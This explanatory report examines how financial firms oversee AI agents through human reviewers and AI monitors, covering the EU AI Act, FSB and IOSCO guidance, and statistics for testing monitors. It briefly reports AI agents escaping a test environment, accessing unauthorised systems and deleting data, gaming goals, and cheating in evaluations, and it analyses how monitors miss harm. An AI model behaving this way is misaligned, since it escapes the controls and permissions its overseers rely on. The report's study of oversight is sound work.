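The guide also points to a draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. It was still under development when AESIA revised the guide in December 2025. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, a system that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The standard could settle much that Article 14 leaves open. Laux and Ruschemeier want it to include at least a reference to the state of research on automation bias. Having every firm test its own oversight arrangements would provide the best evidence but would be expensive, and they doubt that standard-setters would require it. They suggest a checklist reviewed by psychologists instead.

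### Later dates, but the same duties

Article 14 was due to apply to credit scoring and the other uses in Annex III from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI changed that date days before the deadline.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses listed in Annex III, including credit and insurance | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

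The EU attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities, which it feared would make compliance much more expensive. That is a fair reason, since a provider that guessed wrongly about the standard might have had to redesign its system. But the delay also means that for another 16 months the Act does not require any bank to assign someone to oversee its lending model.

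The amending regulation left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but softened a general duty in Article 4 to make sure that staff know enough about AI. Firms must now support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the necessary competence and training, so a bank cannot rely on the softer duty for them.

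The regulation also provides for Commission guidelines on deployers' duties under Article 26, in addition to those already planned on Article 14. These could clarify whether a manager with a live dashboard is enough, how much time counts as support, and whether firms should test their overseers. The draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only classification.

The high-risk rules apply to a credit-scoring system that a provider put on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Further copies of the same model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. The regulation does not specify whether retraining a model on new data is a significant change, although retraining can alter which applicants are refused.

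This exemption gives banks a reason to keep using old models that they might otherwise have replaced with better ones. A bank that launched its lending model in November 2027 could run it for years without assigning overseers under the Act. Applicants it refused would have to rely on the GDPR.

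## What global financial standard setters say about AI that monitors AI

The EU AI Act requires people to oversee AI that scores borrowers, but many of the AI agents that banks are introducing do other work, such as detecting fraud or answering customers' questions. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) addressed oversight of these agents in guidance for financial firms, which it published as a draft in June 2026 and in final form on 15 October. In the draft, the FSB accepted that AI may sometimes have to monitor AI, but in the final version it put more weight on human approval. In May, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of securities regulators, finished a toolkit that mentions experiments with AI as a "judge" of other AI. Neither the guidance nor the toolkit is binding.

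### Why agents are hard to oversee

When the draft came out, The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reported the FSB's warning that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed". An agent might stray from what the firm intended before staff can notice or step in.

The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* explains that an agent can also take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. Suppose a bank's agent needs 300 steps to handle a complaint and gets 99.9% of them right. If the mistakes are independent, about 26% of complaints will involve at least one. With 1,000 complaints a day, the bank would have 300,000 steps to check. At ten seconds each, that would take about 119 full-time reviewers.

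An AI agent's reply can look fine even if the agent searched other customers' accounts to write it. Checking only the final replies can miss such searches, though it would take far fewer people. In its draft, the FSB therefore recommends that firms record an agent's key intermediate steps, including the tools and data it used and its reasoning at each decision. Firms should watch for agents that query databases or open customer records beyond what the task requires. According to The Asian Banker, the FSB also expects that some firms will need a second AI agent to help monitor these steps.

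### Sound Practice 10

The tenth of the draft's 12 "sound practices" covers human oversight. Under this practice, firms should match their oversight to how important, risky, autonomous, complex and explainable each use of AI is.

The draft's three elements of meaningful oversight are ability, authority and incentive. The EU's trading rules, its data protection guidelines and the AI Act all omit incentive. The FSB suggests that firms could judge overseers partly on the quality of their decisions, which would discourage them from accepting the AI's output without much thought. For example, a loan officer whose bonus depends on clearing 150 files a day might then earn part of it for the mistakes she finds.

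The FSB also wants firms to track when people override the AI and use that information to improve the system and the oversight. This is sensible if the overseers are careful, but if tired officers approve nearly everything and the bank retrains its model on their approvals, the model will learn to repeat its mistakes.

The draft lists six common forms of oversight, which firms may combine.

| Form | What people do | The FSB's example |
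| --- | --- | --- |
| Human in the loop | Approve every decision | Health insurance claims |
| AI in the loop | Respond to alerts raised by AI | Automated alerts about a system's performance |
| Human on the loop | Intervene periodically or when necessary | A chatbot that calls in staff when a customer seems frustrated |
| Human in command | Decide how much autonomy the AI has and set its limits | AI agents |
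| Kill switch | Stop or restrict the system | Algorithmic trading |
| Contestability | Hear appeals against the AI's outputs | Refused loans |

AI in the loop is the form closest to automated oversight. The FSB describes it as a supportive layer that keeps people in control, and says it may become warranted as firms use AI for more purposes. This description fits the cases that raise an alert, but software has replaced human review of the rest, as in the lending example.

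The FSB's chatbot example has the same weakness, although the draft classifies it as human on the loop. Software analyses the customer's mood and decides when to call an employee. A customer who politely accepts a wrong answer about overdraft fees will not seem frustrated, so no employee will look at the conversation. A firm could truthfully report that it had a human on the loop and still depend on software to find the chatbot's mistakes.

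A case study in the draft, described by The Asian Banker, shows how a bank can combine several forms. A large international bank monitors more than 80 million signals a day from payments and digital banking. Its AI agent proposes new rules for detecting fraud, and fraud analysts approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. The system contributed to a fall of over 20% in fraud losses in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with the same period a year earlier.

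The Asian Banker treats this as human in the loop, the most hands-on form of oversight. That description fits the rules, which analysts approve. For individual payments, the analysts are closer to being in command, because they set the rules and software applies them. This seems a good use of their time, because one bad rule could block thousands of legitimate payments, and an analyst can test a proposed rule on last month's payments before approving it. Analysts could not test their decisions this way if they approved payments one by one.

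### Payments and rubber-stamping

The FSB recommends stricter controls when agents handle money, especially customers' money. Firms could require one or two people to approve payments above a certain value. They could also deny agents direct access to payment systems, so that an agent prepares a payment and an employee sends it. Either way, they should keep a record of every transaction an agent makes.

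The draft does not specify a threshold. Suppose a bank's agent pays 4,000 refunds a day, and staff must approve any above €500. If only 40 exceed that limit, staff can review each one properly. But the other 3,960 could total €1.98 million if the agent malfunctioned and paid €500 each time, so the bank would still need an automatic cap on the daily total.

Human overseers may also approve whatever the agent proposes. The FSB suggests that firms analyse overseers' decisions and investigate anyone who consistently approves an agent's recommendations without changes. It also suggests investigating overrides that indicate the agent is persistently going wrong. Software can do most of this analysis, so the FSB's draft in effect recommends some automated oversight of the human overseers.

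Approval rates are hard to interpret without knowing the number of payments and the agent's error rate, though. If an agent is wrong about 1% of payments, there is a 13% chance that a batch of 200 contains no errors and a careful reviewer would approve them all. For 1,000 payments, the chance is about 1 in 23,000, so a reviewer who approved all 1,000 was almost certainly not reading them properly. But if the agent is wrong only once in 1,000 payments, a careful reviewer would approve all 1,000 about 37% of the time.

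When an agent makes fewer errors, it takes longer to tell a careful reviewer from a careless one. Planting errors, which Spain's AI regulator recommends for testing staff, would reveal the difference sooner.

### When AI performs the monitoring

The draft addresses replacing human monitoring most directly in its steps for overseeing generative AI and agents. It says firms should decide how, and how often, people will oversee each use, and that monitoring may sometimes have to be continuous or "performed by AI". Firms and individuals remain accountable either way.

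Having AI perform the monitoring goes further than AI in the loop, in which people respond to the alerts, because the AI might also decide what to do about a problem. A bank's monitor could detect that an agent was opening customer files unrelated to its task, cut off its access and log the incident. The FSB does not say which cases it means or how many problems a monitor may miss.

The draft offers some help with choosing a monitor. In its section on performance, the FSB says that comparing one AI system with another is most useful when the second takes a different perspective, for instance by using different data or methods. The same condition applies to the challenger models that banks use. The FSB also recommends that the staff who monitor a system after deployment should not have helped to design or develop it. The same principle could reasonably apply to software, so that an agent's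 developers are not the only people who build and test its monitor.

The FSB also wants firms to define triggers for moving from one form of oversight to another. For example, a bank might let its AI refund agent work alone while random checks find mistakes in fewer than 1% of refunds, and require human approval of every refund if the rate passes 2%. The switch would work only if the bank had enough trained people to take over or was willing to let refunds wait.

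In May, before the draft appeared, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB had suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important than keeping a human in the loop. A firm can do both, but accountability costs much less to promise, since the firm can name a responsible manager without hiring any reviewers.

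### What firms and their critics asked for

The FSB (2026) lists more than 120 comments. Many came from banks, insurers, trade associations and technology companies. The public-interest groups Finance Watch and Better Markets also commented.

JPMorgan Chase said it was strongly aligned with the FSB's approach. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA) is a trade body for large financial firms, and its Asian arm had responded to Singapore's proposals. GFMA (2026) wanted the guidance to stay principles-based and proportionate, and did not want the practices or case studies to become prescriptive.

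A proportionate approach lets firms argue that automated controls work better than manual steps for lower-risk uses. For example, a firm might use an AI tool to draft replies to routine customer emails. A filter that blocks any reply containing another customer's account number checks every draft the same way, however many there are. An employee who had to approve 800 drafts a day would probably miss some account numbers, as the Citigroup trader missed the warnings in a pop-up. She would also have less time for complaints, where her judgment matters more.

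The argument is convincing when a firm can define the error precisely enough for software to recognise it. It is weaker for a reply that is polite and contains no private data but gives bad advice. The argument also depends on who decides that a use is lower-risk. Under the draft, the firm decides, and it saves money by putting more uses in that category. A mistake in a single email or €30 refund carries little risk, but the same mistake repeated 50,000 times may not.

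Other respondents wanted the FSB to ask for more proof. One individual, Stephen T, proposed five additions meant to turn aspirations into controls that an examiner could check. For high-risk agents, he wanted firms to design, measure and test their ability to switch an agent off, with a target for how long it takes to fully deactivate the agent after deciding to stop it.

A target like this would make the kill switch much more useful. If a faulty refund agent paid out €500 every second, a bank that took ten minutes to disable it would lose €300,000, while one that took a minute would lose €30,000. But the target would cover only the time after someone decides to stop the agent. Knight Capital took 45 minutes to stop its faulty system, mostly because its staff did not know what was wrong. A bank would therefore also need to measure how quickly its monitor detects a fault and how long staff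 take to act on the alert.

EthicAI's *Response to Consultation* gives another reason to ask for tests. The company, which sells assessments of how organisations manage AI, reports a gap between what organisations attest to and what they do. It benefits if regulators share its concern, but its observation fits the cases of TD Bank and Knight Capital, whose internal assessments were too favourable.

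The draft already covers, in general terms, much of what these critics wanted. It recommends kill switches, tests of agents' behaviour and checks on whether overseers are effective. The critics and the FSB differ on how precise the guidance should be. A bank could meet the FSB's recommendation with a kill switch it had never timed, but Stephen T's version would require a measured time, and an examiner could ask to see the test that produced it.

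### The changes in October

The FSB published its final report on 15 October 2026. In a Reuters story carried by The Express Tribune, the FSB said it had strengthened its recommendations on agents because of feedback, firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls involved. The story also mentions policymakers' concern about recent incidents, such as one in July in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

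The table compares the draft with the changes that Reuters describes.

| Subject | June draft | October final report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher-risk uses | Oversight should match the risk | Calls for more intensive human oversight |
| When agents need approval | Firms could require it for high-risk actions, steps outside the agent's original scope and payments above a certain value | Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers |
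| Agents as "synthetic employees" | Firms should adapt their personnel controls to treat agents this way | Removes this advice and warns that agents do not reason like humans |

According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the FSB's final report keeps 12 voluntary practices, and human oversight is still the tenth. The revisions also cover documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. Neither DIGIT nor Reuters mentions the draft's statement that AI may perform some monitoring, so their accounts don't show whether the FSB kept or dropped it.

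The new approval triggers may not reduce automated oversight. A trigger such as "any payment above €10,000" is easy for software to apply, and a bank can test it like a trading limit. But a bank might also want approval when an agent does something unusual or seems unsure of its answer. Software then has to judge when that happens, and if it misses a case, nobody gets a request for approval. The more a firm relies on triggers that need this kind of judgment, the more its human oversight depends on how well its monitor works.

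A bank should also not let the agent decide when a trigger applies. An agent that has misunderstood its task may also misjudge whether the task needs approval. A separate program could compare each proposed action with the bank's list and hold any that match until a person responds.

The case for treating agents as synthetic employees was mainly practical. Banks already know how to give a new employee an identity, a manager and limited access to systems, and how to take that access away. Applying the same routine to agents would have given each one an owner and reduced the risk of forgotten agents continuing to run. The draft separately recommends individual identifiers and documented responsibilities, so a firm can get most of these benefits without treating agents as employees.

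Comparing agents to employees also encourages false assumptions. Employees usually notice when an instruction would lead to an absurd result, and they know they could lose their jobs, but agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways", according to the final report. An agent told to reduce the number of open complaints could close them without reading them. If a bank ran 500 copies of that agent, all of them might have the same fault, whereas 500 employees would be unlikely to make the same mistake at once.

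This warning applies equally to an AI monitor that is given a goal. If a bank told it to catch serious problems and keep false alarms low, it might achieve the second aim by raising hardly any alerts. TD Bank's managers did something similar with fixed rules, avoiding changes that would produce more false alarms. A bank that uses an AI monitor should therefore test how the monitor behaves as well as review its instructions.

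In the final report, DIGIT describes a large life insurer that found during tests that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. Human approval might have stopped the deletion, but only if the agent had to ask for it, while a hard limit on the agent's access would have worked either way.

### IOSCO and AI "as a judge"

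IOSCO's *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* is for the authorities that regulate exchanges, brokers and fund managers. According to The Asian Banker, IOSCO finalised it on 25 May 2026 and reported that some of its members were experimenting with AI that assesses and oversees the performance of other AI systems. IOSCO calls this "AI as a judge".

The judge is typically a language model that receives another system's output along with written criteria. In the lending example, it might read each refusal letter, the applicant's file and the bank's lending policy, then mark whether the stated reason matches the evidence. Unlike a rule that flags missing income figures, it can assess a written explanation. But its errors can be harder to predict, so a bank would have to measure its accuracy before relying on it.

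Unlike the monitoring the FSB discusses, the experiments are run by regulators. A regulator could use an AI judge to review thousands of a firm's decisions and choose which ones an examiner should read. The Mills Review proposed a similar role for AI at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, with staff still deciding when to intervene.

A regulator's experiment with a method is weak evidence that it would accept the same method from a firm. If the regulator's AI judge misses a bad decision, the firm is still responsible for it and may have found it through its own checks, but if the firm's only monitor misses it, perhaps nobody will find it. However, a regulator that has tried the method will know better which tests to ask a firm for.

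### How voluntary guidance reaches national rules

Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* says firms can consider adopting the FSB's practices. The FSB described the draft as a menu but "strongly" encouraged boards and senior managers to refer to it. IOSCO's toolkit is also only guidance, and a securities regulator must use its powers under national law to impose anything from it.

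The most direct route is for a national regulator to put the practices into its own rules or guidance. Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, led the FSB's work on AI while the authority was preparing guidelines on AI risk. Those guidelines are unlikely to differ much from the FSB's work.

The United States shows that a country can help develop international guidance without adopting it at home. Michelle Bowman, a Federal Reserve governor, chairs the FSB committee responsible for the work. Yet two months before the draft came out, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their new guidance on model risk. American banks therefore have fairly detailed international advice on overseeing agents but no equivalent in the domestic guidance on models.

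A regulator can also use the FSB's practices without formally adopting them. Many of the duties in earlier sections are general. A British senior manager must take reasonable steps, and an American brokerage firm must have a reasonably designed system. An examiner deciding what is reasonable for an AI agent could compare the firm's practices with the FSB's.

Firms may adopt the practices before anyone requires them. Skadden advises financial institutions to compare their governance with the FSB's draft and keep a central inventory of their AI. If most large banks do this, regulators will be able to reasonably expect these practices.

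None of this is certain to happen quickly. On 14 October, the day before the final report, the FSB published a review of how countries had carried out the G20's financial reforms. FinWave Japan's *FSB、G20金融改革の実施停滞を検証* (2026) reports that the review identified national legal systems and the way the FSB drafts recommendations as obstacles. The review covered financial reforms in general, but vague advice on AI could meet the same problem. A regulator that wanted to write "meaningful oversight" into a binding rule would still have to decide how much time, authority and information an overseer needs.

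Binding law takes precedence over what standard setters say. A bank in Vienna could follow the FSB's description of AI in the loop, with officers responding promptly to every alert about its lending model, and still breach the GDPR if it had no legal ground for letting software alone refuse applicants whose cases raised no alert.

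## What evidence would show that automated oversight works

A firm that wants a regulator to accept an AI monitor has to show how often the monitor is wrong, but that figure means little without a human error rate to compare it with. If the monitor misses 5% of harmful actions and the firm's staff would have missed 20%, customers may be safer with the monitor. Rules that mandate human review rarely require firms to measure how much the reviewers miss. In studies across several settings, people were often poor at catching a machine's mistakes, though the results vary a lot.

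### How well people check automated decisions

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms, which most research contradicts. For example, police in London judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

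People who overrule the software are not necessarily better overseers, so a regulator can't treat overrides as proof of careful review. Judges in several parts of the United States often rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

Green also objects that human oversight makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, which can be harder than making the prediction themselves. He would put the burden of proof on whoever proposes human oversight. An agency would have to run experiments before adopting an algorithm, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, and keep monitoring how staff use it afterwards.

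Green opposes simply replacing reviewers with software, and would rely mainly on algorithms only where they are trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. His criticism concerns people who judge individual decisions, not managers who test a monitor or set its limits. An AI monitor should still have to meet the same burden of proof.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, lists similar problems in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) but is more optimistic about fixing them. It warns against assuming that a system will refer unusual cases to a person, or that people and machines together always do better than either alone. It recommends giving reviewers enough time, training them on examples of the system's failures, and letting them overrule it without fear of consequences.

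An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That rate alone does not show that police trusted the system blindly. An experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms is more informative because the researchers knew which AI suggestions were wrong. The radiologists' accuracy fell significantly when the AI's suggestion was incorrect.

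### Experiments with bankers, recruiters' tasks and company reports

The EU's Joint Research Centre tested people who might do this work in a bank. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a loan or a job, and earned more if a chosen applicant performed well.

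In the study, 460 participants decided alone, 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women, while those who used the generic AI discriminated against women. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

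Yet even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust machine advice, rather than automation bias. For a bank, this may be worse than deference, because the reviewers lost much of the benefit of the AI's advice and still let its discrimination through.

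An American experiment found much more deference. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose among equally qualified candidates for 16 jobs with simulated AI recommendations, some of them racially biased. According to the University of Washington (2025), participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. With biased recommendations, they followed the AI about 90% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. The two experiments measured somewhat different things, but their results differ enough that a firm should test its own reviewers instead of relying on figures from other people's.

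The design of the review task also affects how many errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check carbon emission figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People who had to correct the errors they spotted accepted more errors than people who didn't. A bank creates the same problem if its officers must write a paragraph to overrule the lending model but can agree with it in one click.

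People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. The bonus result casts some doubt on the FSB's draft, which treats incentive as part of meaningful oversight. A bonus for a short online task is a weak test of what a banker would do to protect a career, but firms should not assume that paying for accuracy will improve it.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants replaced their own answer with the AI's wrong one in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. These are errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice. The experiment did not measure errors of omission, in which a person overlooks something because the machine did not flag it.

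A monitor that selects cases for review mainly causes errors of omission. Experiments on how people respond to advice therefore provide little evidence of how many errors such an arrangement misses, which is a serious gap.

Asking people to make their own decision before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, according to the research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). But deciding first takes as long as ordinary human review, so a firm that asks for it in every case gives up most of the time it hoped to save. Explanations help when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task from scratch, but they can also make wrong answers more persuasive.

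### How well AI models judge other systems

AI models can make the same mistakes as human reviewers. When Lianmin Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge in 2023, it agreed with people more than 80% of the time about which of two chatbot answers was better, roughly as often as people agreed with each other. Newer models are much more capable, but this kind of agreement is limited evidence for a bank. Loan officers may disagree about whether a refusal was fair, which is harder to judge than which chatbot answer they prefer. And a model that always agreed with biased officers would be just as biased.

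Models also tend to favour their own work. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that language models gave their own summaries higher scores than other summaries that human readers considered equally good. The better a model was at recognising its own writing, the stronger the preference. A bank that uses the same model to write and check its refusal letters should therefore expect inflated scores.

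Using a different company's model helps less than one might hope. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

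An AI judge may also defer to other software, as people do. *Trusting the Tool* tests whether language models that look for security flaws in programs rely too much on an analysis tool's assurances. It also tests remedies borrowed from research on people, including making the model commit to an answer before seeing the tool's findings. A bank could similarly have its AI judge assess the applicant's file before seeing the lending model's reasons for refusal.

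### What a 95% catch rate means

Suppose a firm's AI agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 1,000 are harmful. A monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 8.7% of the alerts flag harmful actions. The monitor seldom flags a harmless action, but harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate produces thousands of false alarms. If all these alerts came in one day and each took a minute to review, the firm would need 26 full-time reviewers to clear them.

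The reviewers would see more than ten false alarms for every correct alert, so they would learn to dismiss alerts. If they wrongly dismissed a tenth of the 950 correct alerts, another 95 harmful actions would go through, nearly twice as many as the monitor missed.

Overall accuracy would be useless here because the monitor classifies 99.0% of actions correctly, while a program that never flagged anything would classify about 99.9% correctly. A regulator should ask separately for the share of harmful actions the monitor misses and the share of harmless actions it flags.

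The firm might have staff read a random sample of unflagged actions to look for harmful ones that were missed. A sample of 3,000 would contain 0.15 misses on average, and staff would have an 86% chance of finding none. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would have to read about 59,000 actions, which would take nearly 1,000 hours at a minute each.

Finding no harmful actions in a sample is also weak evidence that the monitor works. If staff check 3,000 unflagged actions and find none that are harmful, the firm can be 95% confident that no more than about one in 1,000 unflagged actions is harmful. At that rate, about 989,000 unflagged actions would include 989 harmful ones. If the monitor caught 950, it could be missing about half of all harmful actions and still pass this check.

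The EDPS raises two other problems with sampling. Reviewers usually find a mistake only after it has caused harm, and errors affecting people outside the sample may go unnoticed, especially if the system works badly for a particular group. The EDPS suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

This can make sampling much more productive. Suppose half of the 50 misses are among the 20,000 actions that scored just below the monitor's alert threshold. Reviewing a sample of 3,000 from that group would find about four misses. It would not find harmful actions that the monitor confidently rated as harmless, and those may be the most worrying.

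### Planting known violations

A seeded test avoids the problem that violations are rare, because every item in it is a violation. If testers plant 300 representative violations and the monitor catches them all, the firm can be 95% confident that the monitor misses no more than about 1% of such violations. A monitor that missed 1% of them would catch all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049).

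If the monitor missed 15 of the 300 planted violations, the best estimate of its miss rate would be 5%, with a plausible range of about 3% to 8%. Estimates for each type of violation would be much less certain. If the 300 consisted of ten types with 30 examples each, catching all 30 of one type would show only that the monitor probably misses fewer than 10% of that type. A firm that is especially worried about one kind of harm should plant 300 examples of it.

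All this holds only if the test violations are representative. UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) shows that the measured miss rate can vary greatly with how testers produce the violations. A firm could easily understate its monitor's miss rate by accident. If it draws its examples from violations that the monitor caught last year, it leaves out the kind that the monitor tends to miss. Better sources include customer complaints, refusals that officers reversed on appeal, and problems that staff found without the monitor's help.

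The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, used a monitor to count how often AI models cheated in its tests. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, staff checked the monitor against cheating that people had identified by hand, then reported its counts as lower bounds because it might still miss some. A bank could report the violations its own monitor catches in the same way.

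Airports already run seeded tests on security staff. Threat Image Projection software inserts fake images of dangerous items into the X-ray scans they check, at unpredictable moments. It then tells them immediately whether they found or missed the item. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends techniques like this because people become less attentive when real problems are rare.

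Spain's AI regulator would keep planted errors out of live work, but X-ray screening suggests that a firm can sometimes plant them there safely by using fictional cases. A bank could put an invented applicant's file in an officer's queue and make sure no letter goes out and no record reaches a credit agency. A false payment instruction would be much riskier and belongs in a test system.

### Why two monitors may be little better than one

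A firm might add a second monitor to catch what the first one misses. If each misses 5% of harmful actions and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 0.25% of them (5% of 5%). Of 1,000 harmful actions, two or three would get through instead of 50.

But some violations are hard for both monitors to detect. The correlation between their misses is 0 when a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, and 1 when both always miss the same violations. If each monitor misses a share *p* of violations and the correlation is *r*, the share that both miss is *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

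| Correlation between the monitors' misses | Share missed by both | Missed out of 1,000 harmful actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25% | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 7 |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 26 |
| 1 | 5% | 50 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second monitor misses more than half of the harmful actions that got past the first. It may still be worth adding because it nearly halves the number of misses, but a firm that assumed independence would underestimate its misses tenfold. The second monitor also raises the number of false alarms from 9,990 to about 19,900, if the firm investigates whatever either monitor flags and their false alarms are independent.

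The firm can check for this problem by giving both monitors the same 300 planted violations. If each misses 15 and their mistakes are independent, they should share about one miss, or none. Sharing around eight would suggest a correlation near 0.5 between their misses. This result is more useful than a vendor's assurance that the two products use different technology.

When many firms buy the same product, they also share its mistakes. Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, warns that if many employers rely on one hiring algorithm, the same people may be shut out of jobs everywhere. Similarly, if most banks used the same monitor, several might wrongly refuse the same applicant, and no bank would look worse than its competitors.

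Human reviewers are not automatically independent either. An officer who sees the monitor's verdict before reading the file is likely to repeat some of its mistakes. The EDPS describes a double review in which two people assess a case at the same time without knowing each other's answer, and a bank could set up the same arrangement with an officer and a monitor. The two may still share a bias. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and a monitor the company trained on their decisions would probably reproduce that preference.

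### A test that a regulator could request

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways to check human oversight. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that the system has a stop button and that staff have been trained, including the warning about automation bias that the EU AI Act calls for. An empirical test measures whether staff notice and correct errors.

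Checklists are cheap, but oversight that does not work may still pass them. Experiments are expensive and need people trained in research methods, and their results may not apply to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when the checklist result is unclear. A regulator could require experiments only for monitors that replace human review of many important decisions, and exempt a small firm that uses AI to sort routine emails.

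A test of a bank's lending monitor could use 15,000 past applications, 300 of which contain a planted error. Independent staff should choose the errors, and the regulator could supply some so that the vendor cannot prepare for them. The bank should also enter some of the applications at the start of its process, not directly into the monitor. TD Bank's software never received most of the bank's payments, and a test of the software alone would not have revealed that.

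The bank would then run the same files through three arrangements, much as the Joint Research Centre did. The results below are invented.

| Arrangement | Errors caught, out of 300 | Errors stopped before the letter went out | False alarms left after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officers read every file, without the monitor | 210 | 210 | 440 |
| Monitor blocks decisions by itself | 285 | 285 | 147 |
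| Monitor raises alerts and officers decide; letters go out unless they act | 255 | 180 | 20 |

The officers in the first row are the human baseline. Reading 15,000 files at three minutes each takes 750 hours, or about 107 working days, which a large bank could manage occasionally. The test should hide the errors among many error-free files, because officers who expect frequent mistakes will read more carefully than usual. Even one error in 50 is probably more than they see in ordinary work, so the baseline may overstate their usual accuracy.

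Assuming that human reviewers read every file would also make human review look better than it is. If the bank's real alternative to the monitor is seven officers who read 2% of the files, it should compare the monitor with those seven, not with the 357 officers it would need to read them all.

In the third row, the officers remove most of the monitor's false alarms, but they also wrongly dismiss 30 correct alerts and act on another 75 too late. If the bank had not measured response times, it would have reported catching 85% of the errors, even though it protected only 60% of the affected applicants. The bank could address the delays by holding each flagged letter until an officer has read the file.

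A regulator should ask when each error occurred, when the monitor raised an alert, when a person made a decision and when the decision took effect. It should ask for the slowest cases as well as the median response time, because one alert in 20 could wait overnight even if the median were four minutes.

The bank should set its pass marks before it sees any results. Langer and colleagues warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a firm can always explain afterwards why its own was the best available. If the bank decides in advance that the monitor must catch at least as many errors as the officers who would otherwise do the work, the bank will find it harder to lower the standard later. Whoever assesses the results should have the independence that US bank regulators expected for "effective challenge".

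A good test result does not stay valid indefinitely. Langer and colleagues point out that changes to the AI system or its staff may call for a new test, though nobody has settled how often. At a minimum, the bank should retest after updating either the monitor or the lending model, because a new lending model may make mistakes that the monitor has never encountered. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

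Each retest should repeat errors from earlier tests, so that the bank can see which ones the monitor has stopped catching. It should also include new errors, because if the vendor used the bank's earlier results to improve its product, the monitor could catch the old errors but miss others.

### Violations that are new or disputed

The 1% figure from a perfect seeded test applies only to the kinds of violation that testers planted. The test does not show whether the monitor will notice if staff invent a new way to mislead customers. A firm can ask outsiders to devise violations that its own staff have not thought of, but the outsiders will also miss some.

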